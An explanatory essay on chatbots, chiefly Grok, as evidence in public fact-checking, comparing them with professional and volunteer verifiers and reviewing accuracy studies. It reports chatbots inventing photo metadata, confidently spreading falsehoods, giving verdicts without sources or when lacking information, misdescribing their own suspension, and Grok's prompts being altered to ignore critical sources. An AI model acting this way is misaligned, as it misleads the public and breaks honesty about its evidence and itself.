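# Chatbot answers as evidence in public fact-checking, and the division of labour between model and human verifier

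## How a public fact-check is made, and where chatbots came in

A fact-check is a published judgment on whether a specific public claim is true, with the evidence for that judgment. The claim may come from a speech, a newspaper or an anonymous post. The verdict is usually a short label such as true, false, mixed or unproven. Magazines also use the term for checking their own articles before printing them, but public fact-checking deals with claims that are already public. For a long time, specialist reporters mainly did this work. Since 2021, volunteers on the social network X, formerly Twitter, have done a version of it. Since 2025, many people have asked a chatbot, a language model that answers questions in conversation, and passed on its reply as proof.

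### From claim to verdict

In an invented example, a city councillor writes on X that violent crime in the city is up 40 percent this year, "according to the police", and thousands of people share the post.

Before anyone can check the claim, someone has to notice it. For *Autonomation, not Automation* (2022), Hrckova, Moro and colleagues interviewed nine fact-checkers in Central Europe and surveyed 24 representatives of fact-checking organisations across Europe. They treat the daily monitoring of media and social networks as a separate stage, which fact-checkers widely regard as among the hardest. The organisation then decides whether the claim is worth its time. PolitiFact, an American fact-checking outlet, asks among other things whether the statement rests on a verifiable fact, whether others are likely to repeat it, and whether an ordinary person would hear it and wonder if it is true.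 The councillor's sentence passes because a police count can confirm or refute it. If she had written that crime was out of control, a fact-checker would probably have considered that an opinion and not checked it.

Few claims selected this way are rated true. In *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) reviewed about 116,000 verdicts from 39 professional organisations and found that 8 percent were "true". Editors' preference for checking doubtful claims probably explains much of this, though the count alone cannot prove it.

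The fact-checker next traces the claim to its origin. PolitiFact advises starting with the speaker's own evidence, since people seldom make a claim up from nothing, and then looking for earlier fact-checks on the same subject. The councillor's office sends a link to a newspaper article headed "Violent crime up 40 percent, police say". The article cites a quarterly police bulletin, which is the primary source, meaning the document, recording, dataset or witness that a claim ultimately rests on. The bulletin shows that robberies in one district rose 40 percent, from 50 to 70, between the first quarter of last year and the first quarter of this one, while violent offences across the city rose 3 percent, from 4,000 to 4,120. The headline writer applied the district's robbery figure to violent crime as a whole, and the councillor repeated the error.

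After reading the bulletin, a careful reporter also rings the statistics office and perhaps a criminologist, because a change in how police record offences could account for part of the rise. The fact-checkers whom Hrckova and colleagues interviewed relied on official statistics, original research and domain experts. They used news reports only as background, and never used Wikipedia. The only secondary source they trusted was another organisation's fact-check. They spent much of their time waiting for officials, who choose their words carefully and answer slowly.

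The verdict on the councillor's post is still open to argument, since the 40 percent figure does exist. Check Your Fact's *Our Methodology* describes a similar case, a claim that the authorities stopped "between 1,500 and 1,700 people a day" trying to cross the border illegally. The figure was accurate only if one also counted people turned away at official ports of entry, who were seeking admission legally. Because the claim specified "illegally", the outlet rated it false. By the same reasoning, the councillor's claim is false because it specifies "violent crime in the city", though an outlet with a longer scale of labels might prefer "misleading". Interviewees told Hrckova and colleagues that this last judgment was intuitive and came from long practice. Few of them wanted help with it, but they did want help finding the documents.

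Other people then look for errors in the draft. Full Fact's *How AI can help fact checkers* (2025) describes how staff at the British fact-checking charity give the person who made the claim a right of reply where appropriate, write the article, and hand it to colleagues for review. At Check Your Fact, the editor goes through the text word by word and does separate research, in case the writer missed a figure or some context. In Central Europe, too, Hrckova and colleagues heard of no fact-check published without at least one editor's involvement.

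Most of the better-known fact-checking organisations have signed the code of the International Fact-Checking Network, a body at the Poynter Institute in Florida. According to the network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025*, signatories must disclose their methods, funding and corrections policy, and must document each fact-check so that others can replicate the finding. A reader who distrusts the verdict on the councillor, for example, can open the bulletin and redo the division.

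A fact-checking organisation corrects its own article when it has made a mistake, and it may also press others to correct theirs. In an example from Full Fact, a fact-checker contacted the author of a misreported study on prostate cancer screening. The study's author corrected the report and then approached a newspaper, which printed its own correction. In the invented case, the organisation would call the newspaper about its headline.

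### Three kinds of verifier

The verifier is whoever establishes the verdict and answers for it. In the councillor's case that is a professional organisation, and most of these are small. Of those that answered the International Fact-Checking Network's survey, 61.7 percent had ten or fewer full-time employees. They are thorough and slow, and they leave much unchecked. *Political Fact-Checking Efforts are Constrained by Deficiencies in Coverage, Speed, and Reach* (Wack, Duskin and Hodel, 2024) covers 135 false, misleading or unsupported rumours on X around the 2022 American midterm elections. Professionals checked 63 of them, or 47 percent. The median fact-check appeared four days after the rumour did, and on average 79 percent of the posts spreading a rumour were already up by then.

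Volunteer crowds check posts in hours rather than days. The largest experiment is Community Notes, X's system in which contributors propose short notes on posts and rate one another's. It shows a note only when people who usually disagree both find it helpful, and such agreement is often slow or never reached. In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) studied posts from spring 2025 that users had put to Grok, X's built-in chatbot. Where notes appeared, the median delay after the post was 10 hours for the first written note and 21 hours for the first one rated helpful. Wack and Warren found a displayed note on only 3.3 percent of 29,294 posts that users asked Grok to verify in early 2026.

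The chatbot Grok replies in public when a user tags it. Bobek and colleagues measured a median wait of 2.68 minutes in its first months, and Wack and Warren found a median of 59 seconds in a sample limited to verification requests. These times are not quite comparable with those for professionals and volunteers, because Grok's delay is measured from the user's request, a professional's from the first appearance of the rumour, and a volunteer's from the post. Bobek and colleagues also found that users asked for verification a median of six hours after the post went up. Counted from the post, the chatbot's lead over the first written note was therefore about four hours.

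Because the chatbot answers within a minute, no editor or rater sees its reply before the public does. It also cannot wait for a police press office to call back.

### How a chatbot produces a verdict

Developers build a language model by adjusting a very large program until it predicts text well. Given some words, the model assigns a probability to each possible next word, or fragment of a word. The software picks one of the likely candidates, adds it to the text and repeats this until the answer is complete. Further training, on examples and on ratings of earlier answers, makes the output read more like a helpful reply.

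When somebody writes "@grok is this true?" under the councillor's post, the input to the model includes the question and the post. If the system searches, the model generates a query, a search tool runs it, and the software adds the resulting pages to the input. This step is called retrieval. The answer then draws on both the pages and patterns learned in training, and the wording doesn't show the reader which phrases came from which.

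Published descriptions of two systems that write Community Notes show the sequence of steps. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) presents a system that searches the web and X, assesses whether the evidence is sufficient to justify a note, and only then drafts one and passes it through quality filters. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), from X's own Community Notes team, describes models that can open web pages, search X, and look at images and video, and that reason through the material before they write. These models can decline to propose a note when they find no adequate source. The software also takes up to three drafts from each model for a single post and keeps the best. The drafts can differ because a model draws each word from a set of probabilities, which is also why two people who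 ask the same question can get different replies.

Full Fact distinguishes questions that a text can answer, such as who is claiming what in an article, from the question of whether a claim is true. In February 2025, its staff wrote that they used language models only for the first kind, because judging truth requires knowledge of the world and reasoning, and they thought no model at the time could do it reliably. Search partly turns the second kind of question into the first, because the model can interpret documents about the crime figures instead of recalling the figures from training. But its answer then depends on which documents the search returns.

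If the search returns the police bulletin, the model has everything it needs to check the councillor's post. It may well identify the 40 percent figure as a rise in robberies in one district, taking a minute to do what took the reporter a morning. If the search returns only the newspaper article, the model has a headline that matches the post almost word for word. It will then most likely give a clear, confident and wrong answer, such as "Yes, police figures show a 40 percent rise in violent crime".

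That failure lies in the source, which the model repeated accurately. In a hallucination, strictly speaking, the model states as fact something that neither the retrieved documents nor the world supports. It might, for instance, give a citywide total that appears in no bulletin. People often use the word for any false output, but the two errors need different checks. A checker can catch an invented figure by opening the cited page, but has to go back to the primary source to catch a figure that the page itself got wrong.

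A chatbot produces correct and incorrect numbers by the same process, in the same grammar and usually in the same tone, so readers can't tell them apart by fluency. The Columbia Journalism Review found an AI-written Community Note that placed an incident on 9 September 2025, "after Trump's presidency ended in January 2021", and cited ABC News for it. Donald Trump was in his second term by then. The sentence reads like competent news agency copy, but the error probably came from training text written between his two terms. Human raters kept the note from appearing. Grok's replies appear without this check, and *Who gets Grokked the most?* (Mantzarlis, 2026) lists several breaking news events about which the chatbot confidently spread false information, including the attack at Bondi Beach in Australia.

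Grok also rarely declines to judge a claim, doing so on only 2.1 percent of the posts it answered in Wack and Warren's data. It gave a mixed verdict on another 20 percent. Its answers are often hard to trace to a source. In the same data, 30.4 percent named a source or gave a link, 59.8 percent referred to unspecified reports or searches, and the rest offered no evidence. A professional who published fact-checks this way would breach the fact-checkers' code.

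### What changed in 2025

Three events in 2025 publicly brought chatbots into this work. In January, Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, announced that it would stop using professional fact-checkers in the United States. It had paid outside organisations to check posts on its platforms since 2016. The US programme closed on 7 April 2025, and notes written by users began to replace it. According to Meta's *Testing Begins for Community Notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads* (2025), the company made the change because it expected notes to be less biased, since more people with more perspectives could add context. The programme continued outside the United States, and the International Fact-Checking Network reports that 56.2 percent of the organisations it surveyed still took part during 2025. However, the programme's average share of their revenue fell from 45.5 percent in 2024 to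 34.3 percent.

Bobek and colleagues date Grok's integration into X's reply threads to 7 March 2025. X users could already talk to the chatbot, as heise online's *Grok can now also be marked in posts on X* noted at the time. The new feature let them tag it beneath somebody else's post and get an answer that everyone in the thread, including the post's author, could read.

On 2 September 2025, Community Notes admitted its first AI note writer, an automated account that proposes notes in the same way as a volunteer. Miller and colleagues stress that this changed who may write notes, but that human raters still decide which ones are shown. Raters see a label on each AI-generated note.

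## Three ways to take a chatbot's answer: lead, testimony or measurement

Suppose Grok replies under the councillor's post that police figures confirm a 40 percent rise in violent crime, and one of her supporters shares a screenshot of the reply as proof. How much the screenshot should count depends on whether it is a lead, a piece of testimony or a measurement. People who argue over chatbot verdicts often switch between these three without noticing.

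A lead points to where evidence may be found, and it carries no weight until somebody follows it up. If Grok's reply mentions a quarterly police bulletin, the reply's value depends entirely on what the bulletin contains. Testimony is a statement that people have reason to believe because the speaker vouches for it and they can hold the speaker responsible for it. When the head of the police statistics office tells a reporter that violent crime rose 3 percent, the reporter can quote her without counting the 4,120 offences again, because she has staked her reputation and her job on the figure. A measurement is a reading from an instrument whose error rate somebody has established for this kind of case. Technicians have tested a breathalyser against samples of known strength, for example, and a court can ask them how often it is wrong.

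### Following a lead

A chatbot's answer can be a good lead even if the model is often wrong. A statement is a lead if it names something a checker can examine, and chatbot answers often name a document, a date or an agency. Once the checker has the document open, it no longer matters whether a professor, an anonymous caller or a language model pointed to it.

A tip from a good informant makes a claim more likely even before anyone looks into it, but the extra weight comes from the informant's record, which is measurement, or from her willingness to be named, which is testimony. In practice, many chatbot answers fail as leads because they name no source that a checker could open, as is the case with most of Grok's replies. When a model does supply documents, it has also selected them, so a checker who reads only those may see the newspaper article and never reach the bulletin. Both problems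 also arise with human informants, and reporters have long handled them by looking beyond the tip.

The Associated Press (AP) adopted roughly this view in August 2023. According to Barrett's *Standards around generative AI*, its staff had to treat any output from a generative AI tool as "unvetted source material" and apply the agency's sourcing standards to it. Journalists remained responsible for accuracy. America's Newspapers' *AP updates guidance on generative AI standards* describes a later update that allowed experiments such as translating stories into Spanish, with a journalist vetting the text before publication. The agency revised its guidelines again in July 2026. MediaPost's *AP Revises Its AI Newsroom Guidelines* (2026) reports that AP journalists may now use AI for early-stage research, but AI cannot replace source verification or fact-checking, and a journalist must review every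 output.

### Can a chatbot testify?

Philosophers disagree about why anyone should believe what other people tell them. Richard Moran, in *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005), argues that a speaker who tells someone something offers an assurance by presenting herself as answerable for its truth. Someone who blushes gives off evidence but offers no such assurance. On this account, a hearer who believes the speaker is relying on her and has grounds for complaint against her if the statement is false.

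The argument that a chatbot can also give testimony goes roughly as follows. To assert something is to put it forward as true in a practice where others may rely on it and object if it is false. Developers train chatbots to describe the world correctly, not just to continue a text plausibly. Users ask sincere questions, rely on the replies and complain about mistakes. The practice does not seem to require a human mind, since companies and committees make assertions too. So a chatbot's reply is an assertion, and users may take it as testimony.

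Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn accept part of this in *AI Assertion*. They set two requirements for assertion: a system's outputs must have the function of describing things, and the people who deal with the system must be able to sanction it. Models trained for correctness may meet the first requirement but fail the second, so on this view they do not assert anything. The comparison with companies fails because a company can be fined, sued or shamed. In *Can Artificial Entities Assert?* (2020), Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller instead call what machines produce "quasi-testimony". It resembles testimony enough for people to learn from it, but it lacks the moral standing of a human speaker. Machines also err differently from people, since a small change in the input can produce a large error in the output.

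Tsvi Benson-Tilsen makes a more combative version of the case against machine testimony in *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025), posted on LessWrong, a forum where many people who work on AI safety write. Benson-Tilsen first notes that identical texts can deserve different responses if different processes produced them. A reader who takes a sentence as an assertion expects its author to have good reasons for it, to answer follow-up questions and to stake some reputation on it. Others can then track how often that author is right and trace a claim back to its source. If Carol calls Alice a liar and Bob calls her a cheat, it matters whether both heard it from Eve. Benson-Tilsen argues that model text offers none of this, because it is "said by no one, to no one, for no reason".

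Part of *LLM-generated text is not testimony* is out of date. Benson-Tilsen wrote that no mind behind the text investigates or corrects itself, but a reply to the essay pointed out that GPT-5 already looked up information and revised its work during a task. The reply conceded that the model learned nothing lasting from the exchange. Anyone can also ask a chatbot follow-up questions, but its next answer is new text generated from the conversation so far, and it may defend or drop the earlier claim without anyone having reconsidered the evidence.

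Other readers of the essay thought the mind behind a text mattered much less than whether the text was true. One of them compared a number that disproves a famous mathematical conjecture with a collection of war veterans' first-person stories. If a model produced both, the number would be just as good, because anyone can check it, but the stories would be worthless. Most sentences in a fact-check fall between the two. A reader with the bulletin can confirm that robberies rose from 50 to 70, but if a chatbot's answer includes the words "officials confirmed", somebody has to have spoken to the officials.

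The best-supported part of Benson-Tilsen's case holds regardless of what models are. As one commenter on *LLM-generated text is not testimony* put it, a model's text is not the testimony of the person who posts it, whether or not it is testimony at all. The supporter who shares Grok's reply has not said that she opened the bulletin. If she opened it and said so, she would be testifying herself, and the chatbot's answer would only be the lead that took her there. LessWrong's moderators drew on the essay when they rewrote the forum's rules on model-written text in March 2026, as *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)* explains. Butlin and Viebahn also allow for proxy assertion, in which a person or a company uses a system to assert things on its behalf. An airline that put a chatbot on its website to state its refund rules might be an example. It is much more doubtful that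 xAI, which develops Grok, asserts every verdict Grok posts.

### A known error rate

One commenter on the LessWrong essay considered most recent models more reliable than most people, though only because human reliability is a very low bar. This may well be right, but the argument treats the chatbot as an instrument rather than a witness, so the claim needs a measured error rate to support it.

In principle, a chatbot's error rate is straightforward to measure. Researchers give the system claims whose truth they have already settled and count its wrong verdicts. They can then use the error rate to decide how much weight to give its verdict on a new claim of the same kind, provided the version and instructions are the same. This doesn't require the system to have a mind or a reputation. Researchers have to count false claims judged true separately from true claims judged false, because a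 system that calls everything false will catch every falsehood. The weight of a single verdict also depends on how common false claims are among those being checked.

A chatbot's answer can be treated as a measurement even though the chatbot may give two answers to the same question. Many instruments are noisy, and an error rate measured on enough claims includes that noise. A checker can also repeat the question, but this only evens out the randomness. If every run retrieves the same mistaken newspaper article, ten runs will produce the same wrong figure.

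To treat a chatbot's answer as a measurement, a verifier needs to know which accuracy test applies to it, and that is hard to establish. A system that does well on last year's political claims may do so because a search finds the published fact-check, so the result is a poor guide to how it will handle a photograph that appeared an hour ago. The company may also have changed the model since the test. A newsroom can deal with much of this by keeping to one version, building a test set from its own past cases and repeating the test after each update. It could then treat the answers as measurements for those kinds of claims. Somebody looking at a screenshot on X usually doesn't know which version produced the answer or what else was in the conversation, and can't tell whether the user asked five times and kept the reply that suited them.

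### Photographs from Los Angeles and a bridge in Lancaster

On 9 June 2025 California governor Gavin Newsom posted two photographs of soldiers asleep on a crowded floor. President Trump had sent National Guard troops to Los Angeles during protests against immigration raids, and Newsom wrote that the photographs showed how the troops were being treated. Other users soon accused him of passing off pictures from the 2021 American withdrawal from Afghanistan as new. Dirks, writing for NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, traced the accusation to a user who had posted an answer from ChatGPT.

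*How AI chatbots falsely described photos Gavin Newsom shared of sleeping troops* (Tuquero, 2025) reports that one of the early replies to Newsom was a screenshot of a chatbot's answer. The answer gave the title of a photo set, placed the soldiers at Kabul's airport, cited metadata dating the picture to 19 August 2021, and named a US military image service that had supposedly published it three days later. A person who gave that much detail would probably have seen the record, or would be taking a considerable risk by inventing it, but a language model can produce a title and two dates as easily as "probably Afghanistan", so the detail was no reason to trust the answer more.

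It did make the answer easy to check. Tuquero, a reporter at PolitiFact, searched the image service for pictures from those dates and found no match. Reverse image searches, which look for earlier copies of a picture online, found none from before 9 June. The San Francisco Chronicle had published both photographs that day, citing an unnamed source "directly involved with the deployment". PolitiFact rated the claim that they dated from 2021 Pants on Fire, its lowest rating. Lead Stories' *Photo of Sleeping Troops, Shared by Gavin Newsom, Do NOT Show Afghanistan* (2025) likewise traced the error to ChatGPT. After finding the pictures in the Chronicle, the user who had posted the screenshot wrote that they were clearly not from Afghanistan.

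The ChatGPT answer was a bad lead that sent a reporter on a fruitless search. Those who passed it on treated it as testimony, though nobody had vouched for it. PolitiFact's verdict also rests partly on testimony, since the Chronicle did not say exactly where the pictures were taken and readers cannot question its source. But the newspaper had vouched for that source and would have been accountable for a hoax.

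Tuquero found that Grok's replies also linked the photographs to Afghanistan, and somebody might have taken the agreement of two chatbots as confirmation. That would be Benson-Tilsen's problem of Carol and Bob. Two systems that search the same web may be repeating a single source, even if one also draws on posts on X, although nobody has published an account of how Grok arrived at its answer. Grok was also inconsistent. The Daily Dot quotes a reply to a different user that described the images as real. An instrument that gives opposite readings of the same photographs on the same day might still have a known error rate, but none of the people quoting Grok offered one.

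The BBC's case, six months later, looks more favourable to the chatbot. A magnitude 3.3 earthquake shook north-west England on the night of 3 December 2025, and a picture that seemed to show Carlisle Bridge in Lancaster partly collapsed then spread on social media. Abo Marq (2025) reports in *U.K. Rail Disruptions After AI-Generated Image of Bridge Collapse Circulates* that Network Rail, which runs Britain's railway infrastructure, learned of the picture at 12:30 a.m. and stopped all trains over the bridge. Engineers inspected the bridge, and the line fully reopened at about 2 a.m. In total, 32 services were delayed, according to 1News' *Trains cancelled over AI-manipulated photo of damaged UK bridge* (2025).

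A BBC journalist ran the picture through a chatbot and identified spots that "may have been manipulated", in the words of GDN Online. A BBC reporter also went to the bridge and found it undamaged. The visit and the inspection settled whether the bridge had been damaged, though news summaries that mention the chatbot first can give the impression that it exposed the hoax. Even a perfect detector of fake images could not have settled this, because the bridge could have been damaged even if the picture was fake, particularly on the night of an earthquake. Network Rail could hardly have sent trains across based on an image analysis.

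The suspicious spots were useful as leads. Abo Marq also reports that Naomi Owusu, the head of a digital publishing company, noticed that the light was too intense and that a metal fence normally visible at the site was missing. Owusu said that no single detail proved the picture fake. But anyone with an older photograph of the bridge could check the fence.

### Grok's apologies

In these two cases a chatbot's answers concerned events in the world. Reporters have also quoted Grok about itself. A model that writes replies on X does not thereby have access to the company's moderation records, though people may be more tempted to assume that it knows about its own account. X briefly suspended that account on 11 August 2025. After it was restored, Grok gave users several incompatible explanations, which Agence France-Presse and other news organisations reported. One was that the suspension followed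 a statement that Israel and the United States were committing genocide in Gaza. Elon Musk, who controls both X and xAI, wrote that the suspension was "just a dumb error" and that Grok did not know the reason for it. Musk has an interest in how the episode looks, so his word is not conclusive either, but it is testimony from somebody in a position to find out.

On 28 December 2025, Grok generated a sexualised image of two young girls. An apology expressing deep regret soon appeared on its account, and news organisations quoted it around the new year. Kyle Orland pointed out in Ars Technica in January 2026 that a user had prompted Grok to write a heartfelt apology. A request for a defiant non-apology had also produced one. Neither text was evidence of what xAI thought or what it would change, and reporters who wrote to the company received an automatic message that read "Legacy Media Lies".

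Readers understandably confuse Grok's posts with statements from xAI, because people at the company sometimes post from the same account. After Grok posted antisemitic messages and praise of Hitler in July 2025, xAI used the account to apologize and explain what had gone wrong in its code. That statement was testimony, because xAI could be held to it. Readers had to work out from the context which posts came from the company and which from the model.

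The same caution applies to statements that are convenient for the fact-checker. Alt News, an Indian fact-checking organisation, asked Grok whether it was a dependable source for fact-checks, and Grok answered that it was "not a fully dependable standalone source". Alt News called this quite an admission. The statement is true, but the evidence for it is the list of Grok's wrong verdicts that Alt News compiled in the same article, which would be equally strong evidence if Grok had called itself perfectly dependable.

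### Who can change the answer, and who corrects it

Companies give their chatbots standing instructions, called a system prompt, that users do not normally see. In February 2025 users discovered that Grok's system prompt told it to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI executive said an employee had added the instruction without approval, and the company removed it. Until then, when users asked Grok to check a claim about either man, it had already been told to ignore some of the evidence.

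On 14 May 2025 Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI said the next day that someone had changed the prompt without authorisation, directing the chatbot to give a specific response on a political topic. The company then began publishing its prompts. In July the New York Times could compare answers from before and after a deliberate change. Grok had named misinformation and disinformation as the main threat to Western civilisation. Musk called the reply idiotic and promised to fix it, and a day later Grok named low birth rates instead.

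Publishing the prompts helps outsiders see some of the changes, but an error rate measured before a system's instructions were rewritten does not cover the system afterwards. It is also hard to see how a chatbot could build the kind of reputation Benson-Tilsen describes when its owner can change its stated opinions overnight and keep the name. A newspaper's owner can also pressure its staff, but editors can refuse or resign, and readers sometimes hear about it.

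*FAccT-Checked* (Sorrentino, Barbini and Gatica-Perez, 2026) defines editorial authority as a combination of the right to decide what gets published, recognition as a legitimate source of knowledge, and responsibility for the result. At PolitiFact the same editors have all three. With Grok, no one does. xAI decides how the system works, many users treat the replies as knowledgeable, and no identifiable person answers for a particular verdict. The paper is about newsrooms that adopt AI, where an editor could in principle take the responsibility back, but Grok's replies under posts on X have no editor who could do so.

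The difference is clearest after an error. PolitiFact's policy is to add a labelled correction explaining how the article has changed. If the mistake puts the verdict in doubt, the three editors who decided it meet again. In July 2025 a user asked Grok about a video of a car hitting an elderly scooter rider, then turning back to hit him again. According to Alt News, Grok placed the incident in the wrong Indian state and described a police investigation there. An Alt News journalist replied that it had happened in Jammu and attached the police statement. Grok replied with thanks, the word "Verified" and the new details.

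The second answer was better and came quickly, but a professional fact-checker had already done the work. The correction was also further down the thread, where someone who had saved the first reply would not see it.

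## How often chatbots get written claims right

To measure a chatbot's error rate, researchers need claims whose accuracy is already settled, and PolitiFact's archive is a convenient source. It goes back to 2007 and labels each claim True, Mostly True, Half True, Mostly False, False or Pants on Fire. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) used it in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* to test 15 language models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek. The paper appeared in November 2025, but the models date from July 2024 to March 2025, and their makers have since replaced them.

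The researchers gave each model one claim at a time, with the name of whoever made it, and asked for a label or the answer "not enough information". The main comparison covers 6,137 claims. The prompts did not include a date, which must have made some claims harder for the models than they had been for PolitiFact's reporters, because the truth of a claim like "Violent crime is up" depends on the year.

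### Scoring six labels

The simplest score is accuracy, the share of claims a model labels correctly. It can overstate a model's ability, because some labels are much more common than others. PolitiFact had rated 1,931 of the 6,137 claims False, so a program that answered "False" every time would be right on 31 percent of them.

DeVerna and colleagues mainly report macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each label, with every label weighted equally. A label's F1 score is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), so it is low if either precision or recall is low. Precision is the share of the claims a model puts under the label that belong there. Recall is the share of the claims belonging under the label that the model puts there.

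Suppose eight of ten claims are false and two are true. One model labels all ten false. It gets eight right, and its F1 is 0.89 for "false" but 0 for "true", so its macro F1 is 0.44. A second model labels both true claims and six of the false ones correctly, but labels the other two false claims true. It also gets eight right, but its F1 is 0.86 for "false" and 0.67 for "true", so its macro F1 is 0.76.

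The smallest model in the study, Meta's Llama 3.2 3B, labelled about 70 percent of all claims Mostly False and correctly identified almost none of the 639 that PolitiFact had rated True.

The table gives macro F1 for five of the models. A dash marks a combination that the researchers did not test.

| Model | Memory only | Web search | Fact-check summaries | Search and summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
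| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| o1 | 0.38 | – | 0.91 | – |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.14 | – | 0.38 | – |

The models did badly when answering from memory. GPT-4o chose the right label for 27 percent of the claims, fewer than the program that always answers "False", although some of GPT-4o's misses may have been abstentions, which count as wrong answers. Having six labels to choose from also makes the task hard. In an earlier study that DeVerna and colleagues cite, the much older GPT-3 was right on nearly 70 percent of PolitiFact claims when the six labels were merged into true and false.

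Reasoning models such as o1, which generate long intermediate text before answering, scored only 0.06 higher on average than standard models. Web search greatly improved the results of OpenAI's models but did not improve those of Google's. With search on, Gemini 2.0 Flash gave a web address in only 14 of its 6,137 answers, while GPT-4o cited at least one page for 64 percent of the claims.

### Reading a verdict or investigating a claim

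The models scored highest when the researchers supplied the evidence. The researchers had GPT-3.5 summarise 24,451 PolitiFact articles and stored the summaries in a database. For each claim, software looked up the three, six or nine summaries closest to it in meaning and added them to the prompt. This raised the reasoning model o3-mini's score from 0.27 to 0.90 and GPT-4o's from 0.26 to 0.90.

Each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, and the software placed the article about the claim being tested among its first three results 96 percent of the time. A model could therefore score well by finding the matching summary and copying the verdict. The experiment shows that a capable model can recognise a published fact-check of a claim and follow its verdict. It doesn't establish the broader conclusion DeVerna and colleagues draw, that models are limited by their access to the right information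 and not by how they reason over it.

Testing whether a model can weigh evidence would take a different experiment. Deleting the verdict labels would not be enough, because GPT-3.5 had instructions to focus each summary on the article's main conclusion. For the councillor's crime figures, the researchers would have to give the model the police bulletin and leave out any article that already included the result of the division.

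Still, finding and applying an old fact-check is useful work. Politicians repeat themselves, and PolitiFact's own reporters look for earlier fact-checks before they start on a claim. The task was also not trivial for every model, since Llama 3.2 3B scored only 0.38 even with the answers in the prompt. When the database search missed the right article, models were supposed to reply that they lacked information, but they often gave a verdict anyway, which is worrying in a tool for checking claims nobody has checked yet.

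The same doubt applies to the web search results. In 46 percent of its answers, GPT-4o with search linked to the PolitiFact article that had settled the claim. Its score of 0.76 therefore also partly reflects how well it reads a published verdict. DeVerna and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test how the models handle newly emerging claims.

### When the fact-checkers disagree

Most of the posts that people ask chatbots about on X have no published verdict. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, hired professional fact-checkers to rate a sample of these posts and compared the ratings with answers from Grok and from Perplexity, a chatbot built around web search that also replied to users on X in 2025.

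The figures in *@Grok Is This True?* changed between versions. The first, from February 2026, used 100 posts. Grok agreed with the human ratings 54.5 percent of the time and Perplexity 57.7 percent, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0 percent of the time. A newer version, which Wack and Warren cite, has 188 posts and three fact-checkers. In it, Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9 percent of the time and the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3 percent of the time, narrowing the gap from 9.5 percentage points to 1.4.

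The larger sample deserves more weight. But the two results may describe slightly different systems, because in the first version the copies of Grok available to developers agreed with the fact-checkers more often than the public account did.

The 57.9 percent figure for Grok is how often its verdicts matched other verdicts, which can differ from how often they were correct. If three fact-checkers and a chatbot all relied on the same mistaken newspaper article, they would all reach the same wrong verdict.

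Agreement can also be much lower than accuracy. If two fact-checkers are each right on 77 percent of posts, make unrelated mistakes, and never choose the same wrong label, they will both be right on about 59 percent of posts (0.77 × 0.77) and will agree only on those. A chatbot that was never wrong would agree with either of them 77 percent of the time. On the same assumptions, one that agreed with them 58 percent of the time would be right on about 75 percent of posts. A system more accurate than the professionals could therefore agree with them more often than the 59 percent of the time they agree with each other.

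These assumptions are generous to everyone, and the real figures could have another explanation. The fact-checkers may have agreed on almost every plain falsehood and split over posts that were accurate but misleading, where two competent people can read the same evidence and choose neighbouring labels. In that case, many of the disagreements would not be mistakes. Still, a rate near 60 percent implies that a single hired professional's rating is an unreliable answer key. A test that uses one can show that Grok-3 matched a professional about as well as another professional did, but not that either was reliable. Verdicts from an organisation such as PolitiFact are probably more consistent, because several editors have to agree on a label before it is published.

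Clearer rules can help judges agree. For *NewsBench*, a set of tests of chatbots' political answers, Wilde, Fisher and colleagues (2026) had experts sort the sources cited in the answers by type. After the researchers refined the guidelines, the experts' agreement rose from 0.74 to 0.82, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Specialists with fact-checking experience also judged single claims taken from the answers. They were to mark a claim false only if clear evidence contradicted it, and true otherwise. A more senior expert settled their disagreements. This rule leaves less room for disagreement, but it counts ambiguous claims as true.

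The number of labels also affects measured agreement. In the first version of *@Grok Is This True?*, Grok and Perplexity agreed on only 52.6 percent of the posts both had rated, but one said true and the other false on just 13.6 percent. In the remaining disagreements, at least one chatbot gave a rating in between. Wack and Warren found much higher agreement when they had a Perplexity model judge posts on which Grok had given a clear verdict in early 2026. Where the Perplexity model could reach a conclusion, it agreed with 84.2 percent of Grok's true verdicts and 79.8 percent of its false ones. As with the photographs from Los Angeles, agreement between two chatbots is weak evidence that both were right.

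### Audits made only of false claims

NewsGuard's audits use only claims it considers provably false. Its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026) reports that 11 leading chatbots, including ChatGPT-5.2, repeated ten such claims more than 28 percent of the time.

In its 2025 audits, NewsGuard tested chatbots on claims about controversial topics in the news. It put each claim to them in three ways, including a neutral question and a leading question that assumed the claim was true (TechBriefly, 2025). Ten claims in three wordings make 30 answers per chatbot, so one answer changes a chatbot's score by more than three percentage points. The Decoder reported error rates for August 2025 of 10 percent for Claude and 16.67 percent for Gemini, a difference of two answers.

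With so few claims, the average moves a lot from month to month. NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) gives a failure rate of 25 percent, down from 40 percent in June, and the rate rose to 35 percent in August. The chatbots are unlikely to have improved that much in one month and lost most of the gain in the next, so a different set of claims is a better explanation.

Chatbots have more trouble recognising a false claim when reputable news outlets have repeated it. That summer, a story spread that China had sent a military cargo plane to Iran. The freight airline Cargolux denied that any of its flights had entered Iranian airspace, but the Telegraph and an Australian news site had already carried the story, and it filled search results. NewsGuard found that chatbots treated it as fact. A chatbot has a much better chance of recognising a false claim that appears only on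 a known propaganda site.

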